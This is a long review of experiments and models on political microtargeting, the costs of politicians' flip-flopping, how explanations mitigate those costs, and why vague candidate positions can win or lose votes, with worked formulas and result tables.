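People liked moderately tailored messages and disliked highly tailored ones. Gahn's *How much targeting is 'too much'?*, an earlier conference version, adds that readers responded well to a message that matched one of their characteristics. Highly tailored messages received lower approval than untailored ones. The pattern was the same whether or not the message acknowledged using personal data. The backlash was strongest among men who saw advertisements tailored to their gender.

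Gahn and Tappin both found that matching a message to one characteristic of the recipient could help. Matching more characteristics brought no further benefit in Tappin's experiments and did harm in Gahn's. This is probably because Tappin's model used the extra information to choose among finished videos, so viewers didn't see anything more specific, while Gahn's readers saw messages that described people like them more and more exactly.

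German parties seldom tailor their messages that closely. In her dissertation, *Debunking the Myth of Targeted Political Advertising*, Gahn finds that they often target broadly and fail to match their messages to the issues voters care about. Her respondents may therefore have been reacting partly to the novelty of highly tailored messages, and that reaction might fade if such messages became common.

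### Is it recognition that puts readers off?

Gahn argues that people welcome a relevant message until it fits them so closely that they recognise a campaign tactic, and then they punish the party for using it. That penalty would reflect a judgment about the party's character. The ratings in her study are consistent with this explanation, but they would look similar if readers disliked highly tailored messages for some other reason.

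If worries about privacy caused the backlash, openly mentioning personal data should make it worse, yet Gahn found the same pattern without such a mention. Privacy may still matter, because someone who reads a message that fits her age, sex and village may guess that the party has a file on her. But people's objections to the use of data seem to depend on who is using it. *Citizens’ Acceptance of Data-Driven Political Campaigning* (2024) asked 14,390 people in 25 countries to judge descriptions of political advertisements, and acceptance depended mainly on the sender and the issue.

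Alternatively, recipients might dislike narrow promises, even ones that include them. A plan for older women in the countryside leaves out most people, and recipients may think the party has its priorities wrong. Researchers could test this by putting the same text on a public poster and in a personal message. If people disliked both versions equally, the cause would be narrowness. If they disliked only the personal one, it would be recognition or privacy.

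Neither of these explanations fits the reaction among men well. Men are about half the electorate, so a promise to them is hardly narrow, and most people don't regard their sex as a secret. Recognition could explain the reaction if parties so rarely address men as men that the attempt looks odd. Status could also explain it, since men, like the city dwellers in Haffert and colleagues' experiment, may dislike a politician who draws attention to their membership of an advantaged group. Gahn's result can't distinguish between recognition and status.

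A more direct way to test the effect of noticing tailoring is to tell people that a message has been tailored and see whether they like it less. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three online studies that did this, with 666, 432 and 669 participants. All of them had scored especially high or low on openness to experience, a personality trait that includes curiosity about new ideas. Each participant rated 15 political ads taken from Facebook, ten that suited their personality and five that didn't. Five of the ten matched ads came with a pop-up warning that the ad was probably the result of psychological microtargeting.

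Without the warning, matched advertisements scored 0.15 to 0.22 points higher than unmatched ones on a five-point scale of self-reported persuasiveness. The warning lowered their scores by only 0.03 points in the first two studies and 0.06 in the third. Carrella and colleagues conclude that it made no practical difference because, even allowing for sampling error, these effects were within 0.126 points of zero. But that margin is nearly as large as the advantage from tailoring. The warning removed about 12% of that advantage in the first study, 22% in the second and 37% in the third, so warnings may have more effect than they conclude. Still, matched advertisements scored higher than unmatched ones even with a warning, so the participants showed nothing like Gahn's backlash.

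The two findings may be compatible, because Carrella and colleagues matched only one trait, and Gahn's readers also liked messages that matched one characteristic. The pop-up studies removed the advertiser's name, so participants had no party to punish. Participants knew the researchers had learned their personalities from surveys they had answered voluntarily, which may have seemed less intrusive than tracking. Some may have taken the warning as a sign that the advertisement would suit them. The studies show that readers can like a message they know was tailored. If noticing the tailoring causes the backlash, it probably does so only when the tailoring is excessive or readers can blame a particular sender.

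All these experiments measured what people said about a message, which may not predict what they do. *Sensed but Not Told* describes studies of conversations about charity. Changing an AI agent's emotional language and apparent personality in these conversations affected people's trust and empathy but didn't consistently change their donation decisions.

### Telling each side a different truth

The experiments so far tailor arguments for a known policy. A campaign can also tailor what it tells people about the policy itself, and *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova 2024) models when that could win an election. Policies lie on a line from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right), with the status quo at 0. A challenger has a fixed policy *x*, which he knows and the voters don't. He can't lie, but he can be selective, so if his policy is 0.1, he may say that it lies between −0.4 and 0.2. He knows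 each voter's ideal point *v* and sends each voter a private message, so in Druckman's terms he is matching issue positions.

A voter's loss is the square of the distance between her ideal point and the policy. By choosing the challenger over the status quo, she therefore gains

*v*² − (*v* − *x*)² = 2*vx* − *x*².

If she is unsure about *x*, she uses the average, 2*v* × E[*x*] − E[*x*²], where E means expected value. The second term always counts against the challenger, so she votes for him only if she expects his policy to be on her own side of zero. When everyone has the same information, voters on the left and right can't both expect his policy to be on their side, so a challenger who needs both groups will lose if he campaigns in public.

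Private messages give the challenger a chance of winning. Suppose that left voters' ideal point is −0.2, right voters' is 0.4, and every policy on the line is equally likely. The challenger tells left voters that his policy is between −0.4 and 0.2, and right voters that it is between −0.4 and 0.8, whenever each claim is true. Otherwise he tells that group nothing useful. After hearing these claims, left voters expect a policy of −0.1 and right voters expect 0.2. Both groups are then indifferent between him and the status quo, and the model assumes that they vote for him. He wins whenever his policy is between −0.4 and 0.2, which happens 30% of the time. When he wins with any policy other than 0, one group has voted for a policy it would have rejected had it known the truth.

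The voters in Titova's model know the challenger's strategy and draw the correct conclusions from the message they receive, but the tactic works only under two conditions. First, voters must not learn what he told the other side. If a newspaper printed both messages, right voters would see that his policy is between −0.4 and 0.2, expect it to be −0.1, on the left, and reject him. Second, they must vote to express a preference rather than to affect the result. A right voter who thought about when her vote could matter would realise that it matters only if left voters support him too. She could infer from this alone that his policy is at most 0.2, and she would reject him without seeing the other message.

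Titova argues that this second condition is more likely to hold in large elections, where a single vote almost never decides the result, and recommends publishing all campaign advertisements. The tactic is easier when voters are more extreme, because they are less satisfied with the status quo. If right voters' ideal point moves from 0.4 to 0.5, the challenger's chance of winning rises to about 34%. The tactic also works only if voters can trust what the challenger says. If he could lie freely, private messages would give him no advantage over public ones.

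The model covers only messages that leave the policy uncertain. If the licensing group publishes its bill, giving parents and workers different reasons no longer misleads them about the policy. The model also leaves out voters' judgments of a candidate's character. Right voters who see both messages reject the challenger only because they now expect a policy they dislike. Real voters might also think less of him for having kept the other message from them, and he could then lose some who would otherwise have accepted the policy.

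## What politicians lose by changing position, and when an explanation helps

A politician's change of position over time is harder to hide than incompatible promises to two audiences, because opponents and journalists keep records. During the 2004 presidential campaign, the Democratic candidate John Kerry tried to explain two votes on military spending by saying, "I actually did vote for the $87 billion before I voted against it." Robison cites the remark as an infamously poor explanation. Experiments on repositioning test how much such a change hurts a politician and whether a better explanation would reduce the damage.

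Psychologists ran the first of these experiments in the late 1970s and early 1980s, after critics accused President Jimmy Carter of "waffling". According to Gooch, each study had between 44 and 199 participants, all college students, and only one had more than 100. In one study, participants thought a person who had changed position was a worse leader, less decisive and less reliable than one who hadn't. Later experiments are much larger, and several can separate the support politicians lose because voters think less of their character from the support they lose by moving away from voters' views.

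### Frequent changers in Flanders

Meijers (2024), in *The Way She Moves*, isolated the effect of changing position on judgments of a candidate's character. In December 2022, he showed 6,957 users of an online voting guide in Flanders, Belgium, a newspaper-style report card on a fictional candidate. Some read that the candidate had changed position more often than other representatives, particularly on childcare, climate and immigration. The rest read that the candidate had changed less often than others and had been steadfast on those three issues. As in Robison's patent experiment, respondents weren't told the direction of any change. The report card also omitted the candidate's party, so they had little basis for guessing whether the candidate had moved toward them.

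Frequent changers scored about 1.0 point lower on a 0-to-10 scale of overall evaluation and 1.1 points lower on trust. Meijers reports these differences as 10% and 11%, and a smaller effect on voting, with frequent changers receiving about 2% fewer votes. That would suggest people think less of politicians who keep changing position but vote for them almost as readily. This is plausible, because a vote depends on much more than character.

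But the gap probably comes from an arithmetic slip. The voting question had only two answers, "rather yes" and "rather no", and Meijers's results table gives an effect of −0.201 on a variable that runs from 0 to 1. That is a drop of about 20 percentage points, from roughly 40% who would vote for the steadfast candidate to 20% for the frequent changer. Dividing the effect by ten, which is correct for the two 0-to-10 scales, turns it into 2%. The standard error in the table is also about what a yes-or-no question should produce with this many respondents. In standard deviations, the three effects are roughly 0.56 for evaluation, 0.51 for trust and 0.44 for voting. So the frequent changer lost about half of his or her potential voters, and the effect on voting was not much smaller than the other two.

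The Flemish experiment had no control group that read nothing about the candidate's record, so the penalty it measured may partly reflect voters rewarding steady candidates rather than punishing those who switch. In Gooch's American experiment, that reward made up about 40% of the difference between a steady candidate and a switcher. If the same were true in Flanders, which nobody has tested, a candidate who often changed position would lose about 12 points in votes instead of 20.

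Meijers also described repeated changes of position instead of the usual single switch. Someone who has changed three times may seem unable to hold a position. Meijers told Dolan (2024), in *No gender bias in voter reactions to political flip-flopping, study finds*, that the largest effect was on how decisive the candidate seemed, ahead of honesty and competence. He had expected voters to punish women more for changing, because people tend to stereotype women as more honest, but found no reliable difference.

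Belgian parties have to compromise to form coalitions, but voters there don't seem to be more forgiving of politicians who change position, at least when they judge an individual whose party they don't know. The sample had too many men and highly educated people, but the results were similar after Meijers weighted it to resemble the population.

### Whether voters forgive a move toward them

A real change of position brings a politician closer to some voters. Reviewers disagree about how those voters react. Robison writes that they still think less of the politician, based partly on a 1984 experiment by Hoffman and Carver. Gooch cites the same experiment as evidence that they impose no penalty. The two reviewers may disagree because they are comparing the politician with different people.

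Suppose a politician used to oppose a policy and now supports it. In this invented example, voters rate a politician 20 points higher on a 100-point scale for agreeing with them about the policy, and 5 points lower for having changed position. The politician's rating then differs from those of two rivals who never changed position as follows.

| Voter's view of the policy | Compared with a rival who always supported it | Compared with a rival who still opposes it |
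|---|---|---|
| Supports it | −5 | +15 |
| Opposes it | −5 | −25 |

A voter who supports a policy penalizes a politician for having switched to supporting it, but still prefers him to one who has refused to switch. Comparing him with a rival who always supported the policy isolates the penalty to his perceived character, because both politicians now hold the same position. Comparing him with the one who refused to switch also includes what he gains or loses by moving closer to or further from the voter's own position.

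Doherty, Dowling and Miller made both comparisons in *When is Changing Policy Positions Costly for Politicians*. Their respondents read about Mark Jones, a fictional state representative running for Congress. In the second of two experiments, Jones took positions on abortion, the retirement age, nuclear power plants and sending American troops to fight the Islamic State. Some respondents also read that he had reversed one of these positions the previous year. Respondents rated Jones higher when he had switched to their position than when he had consistently opposed it. The difference was clear for abortion and the Islamic State, borderline for nuclear power, and too small to distinguish from chance for the retirement age.

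Doherty and colleagues held Jones's current position fixed and found no evidence that the penalty for having changed differed between people who agreed with him and people who disagreed. Robison's respondents also penalized switchers about equally whether or not they shared the new position. Both results match the prediction in the left-hand column of the table. But Doherty and colleagues warn that two opposite reactions may cancel out. Someone who likes the new position may forgive the change more easily, or may doubt that the politician means it.

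The main exception, which Gooch describes, comes from experiments by Croco and by Croco and Gartner on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Respondents did not penalize fictional senators for changing position if the senators ended up agreeing with them. Gooch points out that the public was turning against the Iraq war at the time, and so were many real politicians. People may not see a change as a sign of bad character when they, or half of the politicians they know of, have recently made the same one.

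### When a change wins more support than it loses

A politician who is thinking of changing position needs to know the effect on all voters together. Let *s* be the share of voters who support the new position and *o* the share who oppose it, with everyone else indifferent. Agreement is worth *d* points, and changing costs *c* points with every voter. Compared with keeping the old position, the average change in the politician's rating is

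(*s* − *o*) × *d* − *c*.

Changing position benefits the politician only if *s* − *o* is greater than *c* / *d*. With the invented numbers above, this ratio is 5/20, so supporters must outnumber opponents by more than 25 percentage points. If everyone has an opinion, more than 62.5% must support the new policy. If a fifth of voters are indifferent, the politician needs about 66% of those with an opinion, because indifferent voters gain nothing from the new policy but still dislike the change of position.

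Doherty and colleagues estimate that changing position on abortion would lose a politician support overall unless a supermajority favoured the new position. If the public was evenly divided, the estimated loss was 0.229 units on their combined rating scale. The loss also depended on how strongly people felt. It fell to almost nothing if 40% strongly supported the new position, 40% opposed it only somewhat and 20% were indifferent.

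In unpublished research, Tomz and Van Houweling asked people to choose between two candidates after reading each one's past and present positions on abortion and on taxes for the wealthy. According to *A Guide to Flip-Flopping*, a report in the student newspaper The Stanford Review on a talk by Van Houweling, inconsistent candidates averaged 43% of the vote to their consistent opponents' 57%. Van Houweling described this 14-point gap as the penalty, but a politician who would otherwise have tied loses seven points of the vote.

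One of their examples is an unusually popular change, from favouring lower taxes on the wealthy to favouring higher ones. In their data, 63% of Americans wanted higher taxes on the wealthy and only 7% wanted lower ones. If two candidates both began by favouring lower taxes, the one who switched would gain about 15 points. That is about a third of the 43 points that, according to the newspaper, a theory based only on distance would predict. A move from one side to the centre, which American candidates often make between a primary and a general election, hurt the candidate because his old supporters left and moderates disliked the change.

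Part of the reason is that fewer people expected the candidate to act on the new position. When a candidate had always wanted to raise taxes on the rich, 84% of respondents believed he would try. When he had previously wanted to cut them, only 54% did. Another 36% thought he would leave taxes unchanged, and 8% thought he would cut them.

These doubts make the two costs harder to separate. A voter who wants higher taxes may not object to a change of mind as such, but may still prefer the steady candidate because he is more likely to raise them. This is a character cost, because the voter judges the switcher to be unreliable, but the voter minds the unreliability because of policy. An opponent of higher taxes should find the same unreliability reassuring. Van Houweling suggested a similar explanation for why moderates punished switchers less than partisans did, since many people expect a switcher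 to leave things as they are.

Older changes of position also seem to hurt politicians less. In their first experiment, Doherty and colleagues told some respondents that Jones had changed his position on abortion last year and others that he had done so 20 years ago. The older change did less damage. People may forgive old changes, or they may give Jones credit for having held the new position for 20 years. An experiment could help separate these explanations by varying when he changed while keeping fixed how long he had been consistent since, for example by adding a second change.

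If voters punish changes, politicians have a reason to choose their first position differently. *Strategic flip flopping political competition* (Fournier, Grillo and Tsodikovich, 2025) models candidates who take a position, learn more about what voters want, and can then move closer to the median voter but incur a penalty for moving. When the penalty is high enough, candidates start further from the centre. A candidate who starts on the left will sometimes learn that the voters are on the left as well, and can then win without moving. Candidates can also avoid the penalty for a reversal by being vague at the outset, though vagueness has drawbacks too.

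### What an explanation can recover

Politicians often change position despite these penalties, perhaps because they expect they can explain themselves. Robison draws on McGraw's distinction between justifications, excuses and denials. A politician who justifies a decision accepts responsibility for it and gives a reason. Audiences tend to accept justifications more readily than excuses or denials.

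In his first experiment, in June 2014, he asked 1,550 American adults about an anonymous "Candidate A" and the Dream Act, an immigration bill for people brought to the United States as children. The candidate had stated a position on the bill two years earlier and had recently either repeated it or switched, from support to opposition or the reverse. Some switchers gave no reason. Others said they had come to see the existing system as unfair, either to people brought to the country as children, if they now supported the bill, or to foreigners who wanted to immigrate legally, if they now opposed it. In a third version, the candidate weighed the bill's benefits for education against the strain on government services.

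The second experiment, on the patent bill, had 1,078 participants in June 2015. When PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, confirmed that the member of Congress had switched, the member gave no explanation in some versions. In the others, the member said either that more details had emerged about the bill or that voting the other way would have betrayed a core belief.

Robison combined a general rating with ratings of traits such as intelligence and leadership. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

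| What respondents read | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| **Dream Act** | | |
| Switched, no explanation | Steady candidate | −0.30 (−0.49 to −0.11) |
| Switched, cited fairness | Steady candidate | −0.15 (−0.34 to 0.04) |
| Switched, weighed pros and cons | Steady candidate | −0.26 (−0.44 to −0.08) |
| **Patent bill** | | |
| Switched, no explanation | No mention of the bill | −0.40 (−0.58 to −0.22) |
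| Switched, cited a core belief | No mention of the bill | −0.15 (−0.33 to 0.03) |
| Switched, cited new information | No mention of the bill | −0.04 (−0.22 to 0.14) |

Robison writes that the appeal to fairness halved the penalty for switching position on the Dream Act, but the estimate is so imprecise that the appeal may have recovered all of the loss or none of it. Explaining that the politician had weighed the pros and cons had almost no effect. In the patent experiment, by contrast, both explanations clearly helped. The politician who cited new information scored 0.36 standard deviations higher than the one who said nothing, and about as well as a politician whom nobody had accused.

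Oddly, the politician who had switched but gave a good explanation scored 0.24 higher than the one PolitiFact had cleared of switching. One possible reason is that the cleared politician didn't get to speak. But speaking is not enough by itself. In the Dream Act experiment, candidates who kept the same position and gave reasons for it scored slightly lower than those who kept it and gave none.

The choice of traits may also have helped the politician's rating. In the patent experiment, Robison asked whether the politician was intelligent, open-minded and a strong leader, but not whether he or she was honest. Someone who says it is important not to ignore new information is more or less claiming to be open-minded. The rating might have been lower if it had included honesty.

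Levendusky and Horowitz had already found that new information could excuse a reversal. In their experiment, as Robison and Gooch describe it, a fictional president said he would send troops to stop an invasion of another country and then backed down. Participants rated him lower than a president who had kept his word, unless he explained that new information had changed his mind. Gooch adds that respondents' own policy views seemed to matter less here than in most other experiments, perhaps because the crisis was invented and they had no settled opinion about it. Robison notes that people give presidents more freedom in foreign affairs than elsewhere, and a president can plausibly claim to know things the public doesn't. His own result for an obscure patent bill suggests that the excuse also works for an ordinary legislator, although few people would feel able to contradict a politician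 on patent law either.

In both of Robison's experiments, respondents heard only the politician's explanation for the change. A real opponent would offer a different one, probably that the politician was responding to polls or lobbyists. Participants in the patent experiment were more satisfied with an explanation when it came from their own party, so an opponent's version might do little harm among the politician's supporters and more among everyone else.

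### Persuasion or better motives?

Robison proposed that a justification could work in two ways. It might persuade people that the new position is right, which would reduce the proximity cost. Or it might convince them that the politician changed for good reasons, such as wanting to help constituents, which would reduce the character cost.

Robison tested persuasion by asking respondents for their own views on the Dream Act, on a scale from −3 to 3. When a candidate who had opposed the bill came to support it on grounds of fairness, respondents were 0.48 points more favourable to the bill than those who had read about a candidate with a steady position. Most of this difference came from liberals, who were presumably already inclined to support the bill. The same kind of argument for moving from support to opposition didn't change respondents' views, and neither did an explanation that weighed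 the pros and cons. Robison suspects that liberals and conservatives each remembered the half of the pros-and-cons explanation they already agreed with. Persuasion also can't easily explain the patent experiment, where explanations worked better even though respondents didn't know which position they were supposed to adopt.

In the Dream Act experiment, neither justification made respondents more likely to think the candidate wanted to help constituents or the country. If anything, they put more weight on political motives, such as winning votes, when the candidate gave a reason. This does not seem to have bothered them, since their belief in political motives was unrelated to how they rated the candidate.

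In the patent experiment, Robison asked about motives only when the politician had given an explanation, so we can compare the two explanations but can't tell from the answers whether explaining improved respondents' view of the politician's motives. Respondents thought personal convictions had mattered more, relative to political calculation, when the politician cited a core belief than when the politician cited new information. Yet they rated the politician who cited new information at least as highly overall.

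People who found an explanation satisfactory were more likely to adopt the new position and to credit the politician with good motives. But Robison asked about satisfaction at the end of the survey, and people who already liked the politician may have been easier to satisfy. He suggests that an explanation might instead calm people's anger or signal respect for them. Another possibility, which fits Tomz and Van Houweling's results, is that a good explanation makes further changes seem less likely. If a politician changed position because the facts changed, people might expect the new position to last until the facts change again. Robison didn't ask respondents what they thought the politician would do next.

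### When criticism of the change helps the politician

Gooch expected public criticism to worsen the damage from changing position. His respondents read about a U.S. House candidate who had promised to raise the annual limit on asylum seekers from 15,000 to 50,000. One group read only this. A second read that the candidate still held the position after winning, and a third read that the candidate had abandoned it and now supported the existing limit. Three more groups read about the same reversal and were also asked to suppose that voters, the media or political activists were criticizing the candidate for flip-flopping.

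| What respondents read | Average favourability, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Campaign promise only | 49.0 |
| Kept the promise in office | 53.3 |
| Reversed it | 42.8 |
| Reversed it, voters critical | 46.4 |
| Reversed it, media critical | 46.6 |
| Reversed it, activists critical | 44.9 |

Criticism from voters or the media recovered more than half of the 6.2 points the candidate had lost by reversing. Ratings of the candidate's competence followed the same pattern. Activists' criticism also seemed to help, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

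Gooch suggests that respondents may have seen the criticism as excessive. In LSE's *While the public punishes politicians who flip flop criticism from the media* (2022), a summary of the study for general readers, he calls this "piling on" and says it may explain why politicians under attack like to play the victim. He also notes that Americans have a very low opinion of the media, so distrust could have produced some of the sympathy. But criticism from ordinary voters helped politicians almost as much, so distrust probably doesn't explain all of it.

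The direction of the change might also matter. The candidate moved from a liberal position to a more conservative one, and respondents placed the candidate nearer the middle of the ideological scale. Conservatives who read that activists or journalists were angry about the move may have concluded that the candidate had done something right. If so, the same criticism would help a politician who moved left less, or help with different people. Gooch reports only averages across all respondents, which aren't enough to test this.

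In Robison's patent experiment, even a false accusation of flip-flopping lowered ratings. This seems to contradict Gooch's result, but Robison's respondents learned of the alleged reversal from the accusation, while Gooch's already knew about the reversal when they read that people were complaining about it. An accusation may do most of its harm by telling people that a politician has changed position, so further criticism may do little additional harm.

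A single issue is weak evidence for concluding much more than this. Gooch had predicted that criticism would lower ratings, so the results did not confirm a theory he held in advance. He also compared three kinds of criticism with the plain reversal. The two favourable results had p-values of 0.032 and 0.023, which pass the usual threshold of 0.05 but not the stricter one of about 0.017 that allows for three comparisons. The criticism was also very mild, with no argument, quotation or speculation about the candidate's motives. The experiment shows that an empty complaint about a known reversal probably does little harm, but a detailed attack might do a good deal more.

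### Abandoning a moral stance

Politicians can defend the same position on moral or practical grounds. One may oppose the death penalty because the state should not kill, and another because executions cost too much. In *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution*, Kreps, Laurin and Merritt (2017) tested whether the kind of reason affects how audiences judge a leader who later changes position. They proposed that people regard a moral stance as a stronger commitment than a pragmatic one, so a leader who abandons it might look more hypocritical. But audiences might also admire the leader's courage in admitting to having been wrong about a moral question.

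In scenarios about the death penalty and same-sex marriage, audiences thought that leaders should not break moral commitments. They judged leaders who did so to be more hypocritical and less worthy of support than leaders who had argued on practical grounds. Kreps told the University of Utah that leaders who take a moral stance "look inspiring and persuasive at first", but end up looking worse if they change their minds. Fradera, who summarised the research for the British Psychological Society, points out that most earlier work on leadership had found only benefits in taking moral positions.

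Moral arguments therefore seem to increase the penalty for changing position later. Whether they are worth using depends on how much extra support they bring while the leader holds the position and how likely the leader is to abandon it. A politician who expects to settle for half of a bill takes a greater risk by calling the whole bill a moral duty.

Tomz and Van Houweling found that voters punished changes on taxes more than changes on abortion, which seems to conflict with the result from Kreps and colleagues. But Tomz and Van Houweling compared two issues and gave no reasons for the candidates' positions, whereas Kreps and colleagues compared moral and practical reasons. A voter can see abortion as a moral issue without assuming that a particular candidate has made a moral commitment about it, and taxes may seem like a matter of principle to someone who has heard a politician promise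 never to raise them. In Tomz and Van Houweling's data, voters who opposed abortion were also much more welcoming to converts than voters who supported abortion rights were.

Fritz (2023), in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, objects that such studies leave out details that people normally use to tell a real change of mind from pandering. Someone who reads a short description of a leader can't see whether the leader lost friends or donors by changing, or began to vote differently as well as speak differently. Senator Rob Portman, a Republican, announced his support for same-sex marriage in 2013, after his son came out to him as gay. Voters who knew this had a reason to believe him, and few experiments give participants such a reason. If Fritz is right, Kreps and colleagues have measured how people react when they have little information about a leader's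 change of position, which may still be the situation of most voters most of the time.

The penalty for breaking a moral commitment can also make a promise more credible. Washington Monthly suggests that an absolute promise never to raise taxes may be more believable than a promise to raise them only on incomes above a million dollars. A politician could later lower that threshold and call it a practical compromise, but could not easily excuse breaking the absolute promise. Interest groups ask candidates to sign pledges for a similar reason. As Robison notes, they trust that fear of a flip-flopping charge will hold the signer to the position after the election. Such a pledge is less binding if voters accept "new information" as an excuse for breaking it.

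## When vague positions win votes and when they lose them

Tomz and Van Houweling point out that a candidate who speaks vaguely in a primary can announce a moderate position before the general election without contradicting himself. But he has to win the primary first, perhaps against rivals who say exactly what they would do. Political scientists have proposed several reasons why voters might choose the vague candidate anyway, and experiments have tested some of them.

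### A vague candidate as a lottery

The standard model, from Shepsle's *The Strategy of Ambiguity* (1972), treats a precise candidate as a single point on a policy scale and a vague candidate as a lottery over several points. The voter knows how likely each policy is but not which one she will get, so her choice depends partly on her attitude to risk.

Take Tomz and Van Houweling's scale of government services, on which 1 is a large increase, 4 is no change and 7 is a large decrease. A voter at 4 wants services to stay as they are. One candidate promises a medium increase, which puts him at 2. The other says only that services should increase, which could mean 1, 2 or 3, and the voter thinks each equally likely. If her loss is the square of the distance between the policy and her ideal point, the two candidates cost her

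precise: (4 − 2)² = 4

vague: (3² + 2² + 1²) / 3 = 4.67.

She votes for the precise candidate, although the vague one is also at 2 on average. For a voter like this, the expected loss from a vague candidate is always

(*v* − *μ*)² + *σ*²,

where *μ* is his average position and *σ*² is the variance, which measures how widely his possible positions are spread. The variance is only 2/3 for three neighbouring points, so he would draw level if his range were centred less than a fifth of a step closer to her. It rises to 2 for five points and 4 for all seven. A candidate who might do anything from 1 to 7 would be as bad for this voter as one who promised 2, even though his range is centred exactly on her ideal point.

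Other voters may feel differently about risk. The table shows the same choice for voters whose losses grow with distance in three different ways.

| Voter's loss | Precise candidate | Vague candidate, on average | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square of the distance (dislikes risk) | 4 | 4.67 | Precise |
| The distance itself (neutral) | 2 | 2 | Indifferent |
| Square root of the distance (likes risk) | 1.41 | 1.38 | Vague |

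The third voter minds each extra step away from the policy she prefers less than the one before, so for her the chance of getting 3 outweighs the risk of getting 1. If enough voters are like her, a vague challenger can beat an incumbent whose position everyone knows.

Even a voter who dislikes risk may choose the vague candidate if she is optimistic about him. Suppose the voter with squared losses gives the three policies chances of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, with the highest chance for the one nearest to her. Her expected loss falls to

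9/6 + 4/3 + 1/2 = 3.33,

and she now prefers him to the precise candidate. Half as much optimism would have made her indifferent. Psychologists call it projection when people fill the gaps in a vague statement with their own views.

### Do voters like to gamble?

In the lottery model, vagueness wins votes only if voters are optimistic or like risk, and there may not be many who like risk. In *Context-Dependent Voting and Political Ambiguity* (2008), Callander and Wilson write that voters are on average somewhat averse to risk, which leaves it unclear why so many candidates are vague. The evidence is mixed. Tomz and Van Houweling cite Bartels, who found that voters in the 1980 presidential election disliked being uncertain about candidates' positions, and Morgenstern and Zechmeister, who found that many Mexican voters were willing to gamble on an untested opposition party. Callander and Wilson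 cite Berinsky and Lewis's study of American voters as evidence of mild risk aversion, whereas Tomz and Van Houweling say it found that most voters were neutral toward risk.

The political scientist Benjamin Page objected in 1976 that voters might not like risk and that the lottery model could at best explain some kinds of vagueness. He also pointed out that even a voter who likes risk will prefer a precise candidate who stands at her ideal point, because a vague candidate can't offer her anything better.

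Page's own explanation was about emphasis. Voters pay limited attention to politics, so candidates want them to spend it on goals that nearly everyone shares, such as peace, prosperity and honest government, and say little about issues that divide people. In 1952, Dwight Eisenhower promised "I shall go to Korea" to end the war there, without saying how he would end it. (A broad declaration on AI can likewise name a danger that all its signatories fear without choosing a law.)

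The two accounts differ on what happens when voters notice the vagueness. In the lottery model, voters who like risk know the candidate is vague and prefer him for it. In Page's account, vagueness works because voters are thinking about something else, so it should work less well once an opponent or an event draws their attention to the issue.

### Choosing between a precise and a vague candidate

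Tomz and Van Houweling ran their experiment in August 2007 with 1,001 adults from a nationally representative American panel. Respondents first gave their own position on government services. They then chose between two candidates on that issue alone, one who had named a single position and one whose position could be any of three neighbouring points. The first vague candidate they saw had said that the government should increase services, or decrease them, "but did not say how much". Most people made two or three such choices, for a total of 2,540. Half of the respondents saw candidates identified by letters such as "A" and "B", while the other half saw a Democrat and a Republican.

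The table shows how often respondents chose the vague candidate, measuring his distance from the middle of his range.

| Closer candidate | Letters only | Party labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precise, by four steps or more | 4% | 0% |
| Precise, by one step | 22% | 24% |
| Neither: both centred on the same point | 32% | 50% |
| Neither: respondent midway between them | 64% | 62% |
| Vague, by one step | 79% | 72% |
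| Vague, by four steps or more | 94% | 98% |

Distance affected choices far more than vagueness did. Averaged over all the distances in the experiment, the vague candidate won 50% of choices, whether candidates were identified by party labels or by letters. When neither candidate was closer, the vague one averaged 48% with letters and 56% with party labels.

But these averages combine two different kinds of tie. When unlabelled candidates were centred on the same point and differed only in vagueness, 32% of respondents chose the vague one. When the respondent stood midway between the two candidates, 64% did. The 48% average gives both kinds equal weight, although the first was probably about twice as common, judging by the confidence intervals. Weighting every choice equally would lower the average to a little over 40%, which would suggest that vagueness hurts candidates more than Tomz and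 Van Houweling conclude.

Attitudes to risk can't easily explain the gap between the two ties. Precise candidates at 2 and 6 are equally far from a voter at 4, so under the lottery model she should make the same choice whichever of them runs against someone who might do 1, 2 or 3. Tomz and Van Houweling suggest that when vagueness is the only difference, respondents may read the description as a criticism or treat vagueness as a character flaw. When the precise candidate is at 6, the voter must also decide whether she would rather see services grow or shrink, and she may think less about who is vague. The two groups of respondents also differed, because people at the ends of the scale could never be midway between the candidates.

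Tomz and Van Houweling argue that the midway tie is more common in real elections because the parties are usually on opposite sides of the centre, with swing voters between them. The other tie may better describe primaries, where the candidates often want to move policy in the same direction and differ mainly in how specific they are.

They also tested how the same person reacted to vague and precise versions of a candidate. Respondents first chose between a precise candidate and a vague one, then between two precise candidates presented as new people. One of these held the first precise candidate's position, and the other stood in the middle of the vague candidate's range. If a respondent chose the vague candidate but not his precise counterpart, vagueness had attracted that respondent. If the respondent chose only the precise counterpart, vagueness had repelled them.

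When candidates had no party labels, vagueness attracted respondents in 39 of the 207 cases where it could have and repelled them in 35 of the other 275. The net gain was four choices out of 482, or 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. When candidates had party labels, vagueness attracted respondents in 16 of 211 cases and repelled them in 7 of 218, a net gain of 2.1 points. The gains were somewhat larger when the candidates were about equally close to the respondent, at 2.6 points without labels and 3.6 with them.

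This test probably makes vagueness look slightly better than it is, because it leaves out the ties in which only 32% had chosen the vague candidate. Tomz and Van Houweling excluded these cases because two unlabelled candidates centred on the same point would have become identical once both were made precise.

### Why some people choose the vague candidate

Some respondents chose between a precise candidate who shared their exact position and a vague one whose range was centred on it. As Page had pointed out, voters in this situation cannot gain by gambling on the vague candidate. Yet 25% chose the vague candidate when the candidates were identified by letters, and 40% did when they had party labels. Some probably made a mistake, but Tomz and Van Houweling's earlier research on voting by issue found an error rate of only 15.5%.

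Tomz and Van Houweling compared these figures with ties in which both candidates were centred on some other point, so a respondent could hope that the vague candidate was closer to their own view. Support for the vague candidate rose only to 34% with letters and 52% with party labels. This suggests that optimism and a liking for risk account for only about a quarter of the vague candidate's support in such ties. They suggest that other respondents may value flexibility and expect a vague candidate to adapt better when circumstances change.

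When candidates had no party labels, people who said they avoided risks were about 9 points less likely to choose the vague one. The difference was about the same for people who felt extremely sure of their own position, although that result could be chance. With party labels, both differences shrank to about 5 points, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

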